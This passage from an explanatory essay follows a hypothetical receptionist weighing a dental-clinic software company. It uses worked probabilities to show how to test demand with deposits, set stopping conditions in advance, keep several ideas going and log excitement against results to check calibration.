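| 1 | 2% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 52% |
| 3 | 28% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 96% |

She has already decided that the next stage, which will cost €5,000 and take six months of evenings, is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 25%. She needs three deposits to reach that, and she gets exactly three. If she had started from her excited forecast of 60%, three deposits would have made her 84% sure, and she might have resigned the next day. Even with two, she would have thought the company more likely to succeed than fail.

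The test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 founders with similar ideas ran it, and 100 of the ideas were good. Of the 100 founders with good ideas, 79 would get at least three deposits and 21 would give up. Of the 900 with bad ideas, 68 would also get at least three deposits. Asking more clinics would reduce both kinds of error, but would take longer.

Her choice of clinics matters too. If she had asked only owners who know her, perhaps 15% would have paid for a bad idea out of kindness. Three deposits would then have left her chance at about 9%, slightly lower than when she began.

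Coali and colleagues suggest that when an idea is new to the world, collecting evidence may not be feasible, and a founder may have to rely on her theory. Even then, she can often test the more ordinary parts of her plan, such as whether the intended users control a budget.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping condition is a result, chosen in advance, that will end the project. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, calls these "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022) and recommends that they include both a state and a date. "I'll stop if it isn't going well" is too vague, because a founder can always find something that is going well. The receptionist writes, "If fewer than ten clinics are paying every month by 30 September, I will stop."

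She can work out roughly whether this is too strict. Suppose a good company would have an 80% chance of reaching ten clinics by then, and a bad one 10%. Starting from 28%, she would be 76% sure the company was good if she reached ten, and 8% sure if she didn't. At 8%, spending another €20,000 to continue after September is worthwhile only if success would be worth more than about €250,000 to her. If she thinks it would be worth €1 million, the ten-clinic threshold is too high.

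She could do this calculation in September, but by then she would have spent six months on the company and told her friends about it, and she could easily change the figures because they are guesses. She might argue that two more clinics have promised to decide in October, or that August was a bad month for dentists. Today she doesn't know which excuses she will need, so it is harder for her to build them into the condition. If she learns something in the meantime that makes the condition obsolete, such as a competitor's bankruptcy, she should write down what has changed and set a new condition before looking at her sales.

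There is little direct evidence that stopping conditions improve decisions. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the founders' training included clear thresholds for deciding whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. Coali and colleagues advise a founder to write down what she expects before she sees a test's results, since otherwise bias may affect how she reads them. But the trials compared whole courses, so they don't show how much the thresholds contributed to the results, if at all. Setting a threshold for judging one hypothesis is also a smaller commitment than promising to give up the company.

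The case for stopping conditions therefore rests mainly on what happens without them. Kahneman's team had an excellent forecast but hadn't agreed on what would make them stop, and they spent years on a curriculum that apparently nobody used. Most of the Canadian inventors who ignored advice to stop never reached the market.

### Having more than one idea

Dropping an idea is easier when you have something else to work on. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (johnswentworth, 2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes Alice, a young woman who has her first big idea. When problems appear, she looks for reasons to dismiss them, because this is the best idea she has ever had and losing it would leave her with nothing. Wentworth thinks fighting the attachment directly is usually a mistake, since most people can't control their emotions that well. He advises her to look for more ideas,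 which she can do without giving up the first. It will matter less to her once she has others.

He speaks from experience. In high school he thought he had found a fast way to factorise large numbers, a famous unsolved problem, and he remembers avoiding the thought of a step that didn't work. He later lost a couple of thousand dollars trading currencies on another idea. Each failed idea was easier to abandon than the one before. One commenter, who usually has several lines of research going, says that when an idea starts to fail, it now just becomes boring. Another has the opposite problem and envies people who can stick with an idea for months.

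These are personal accounts, and nobody has measured whether having more ideas makes people fairer judges of each one. The Italian follow-up is consistent with such an effect, since trained founders stopped earlier and then started an average of 0.81 new projects each, compared with 0.48 in the control group. But stopping early may have given them time for new projects, so this doesn't show that having other ideas helped them stop.

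However, the more ideas a person chooses from, the more she tends to overrate the most exciting one, as in the twenty-idea example. If the receptionist thinks of nineteen more companies, she may find it easier to drop the dental software, but she will need to lower her estimate of whichever idea she favors further. She can reduce this problem by giving the best three or four ideas the same cheap test and choosing mostly on the results.

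### Keeping a log of excitement and results

The receptionist has so far ignored her excitement because she doesn't know how informative it is. She could find out by keeping a log. When she has an idea, she writes down how excited she is, her forecast, and what will count as success and by when. She could also note anything unusual about the day, such as a conference or a good night's sleep. Later she adds the result.

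| Idea | Excitement | Forecast | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patients the day before a visit | 8 | 80% | A quarter fewer missed visits in a month | Yes |
| Colour-code the dentists' calendars | 3 | 50% | Fewer double bookings in a month | Yes |
| Offer evening appointments | 9 | 90% | Three evenings in four full by June | No |
| Software for other clinics | 9 | 60% | Revenue in five years | Not yet known |

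The log has to include ideas that bored her, and she has to try some of those too. If she tests only the exciting ones, she will learn how often they succeed but not whether dull ideas would have done just as well. She could roll a die for each dull idea that is easy to test, and test the idea if she rolls a six.

She will learn about her calibration fairly quickly. If she gives each of 20 ideas a 60% chance of working and only four work, she can be almost certain that she is too optimistic, because someone whose 60% forecasts were accurate would see four or fewer successes only about once in 3,000 times. She can also record how long she expects each project to take. If her projects usually take 1.6 times as long as she forecasts, as the students' theses did, she should allow eight weeks for a prototype that she expects to finish in five.

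Discrimination takes much longer to measure. Suppose she has tested 30 ideas and was excited about seven of the ten good ones and ten of the 20 bad ones. The ratio is 70% to 50%, or 1.4, which would raise a 10% chance that an idea is good to about 13%. But with so few ideas, the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.5, so her excitement could be useful or slightly misleading. With 300 ideas and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.7.

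No one can start 300 companies, but a receptionist might have 300 small ideas about running a clinic over ten years. By logging them and their results, she could learn how far to trust her excitement about appointments and reminders. The log would be much less useful for judging her excitement about a company, whose success also depends on sales, competitors and money. She could partly fill that gap by logging her reactions to other people's new companies when she first hears of them and looking them up a few years later, since she would have no stake in them and would not have to start them.
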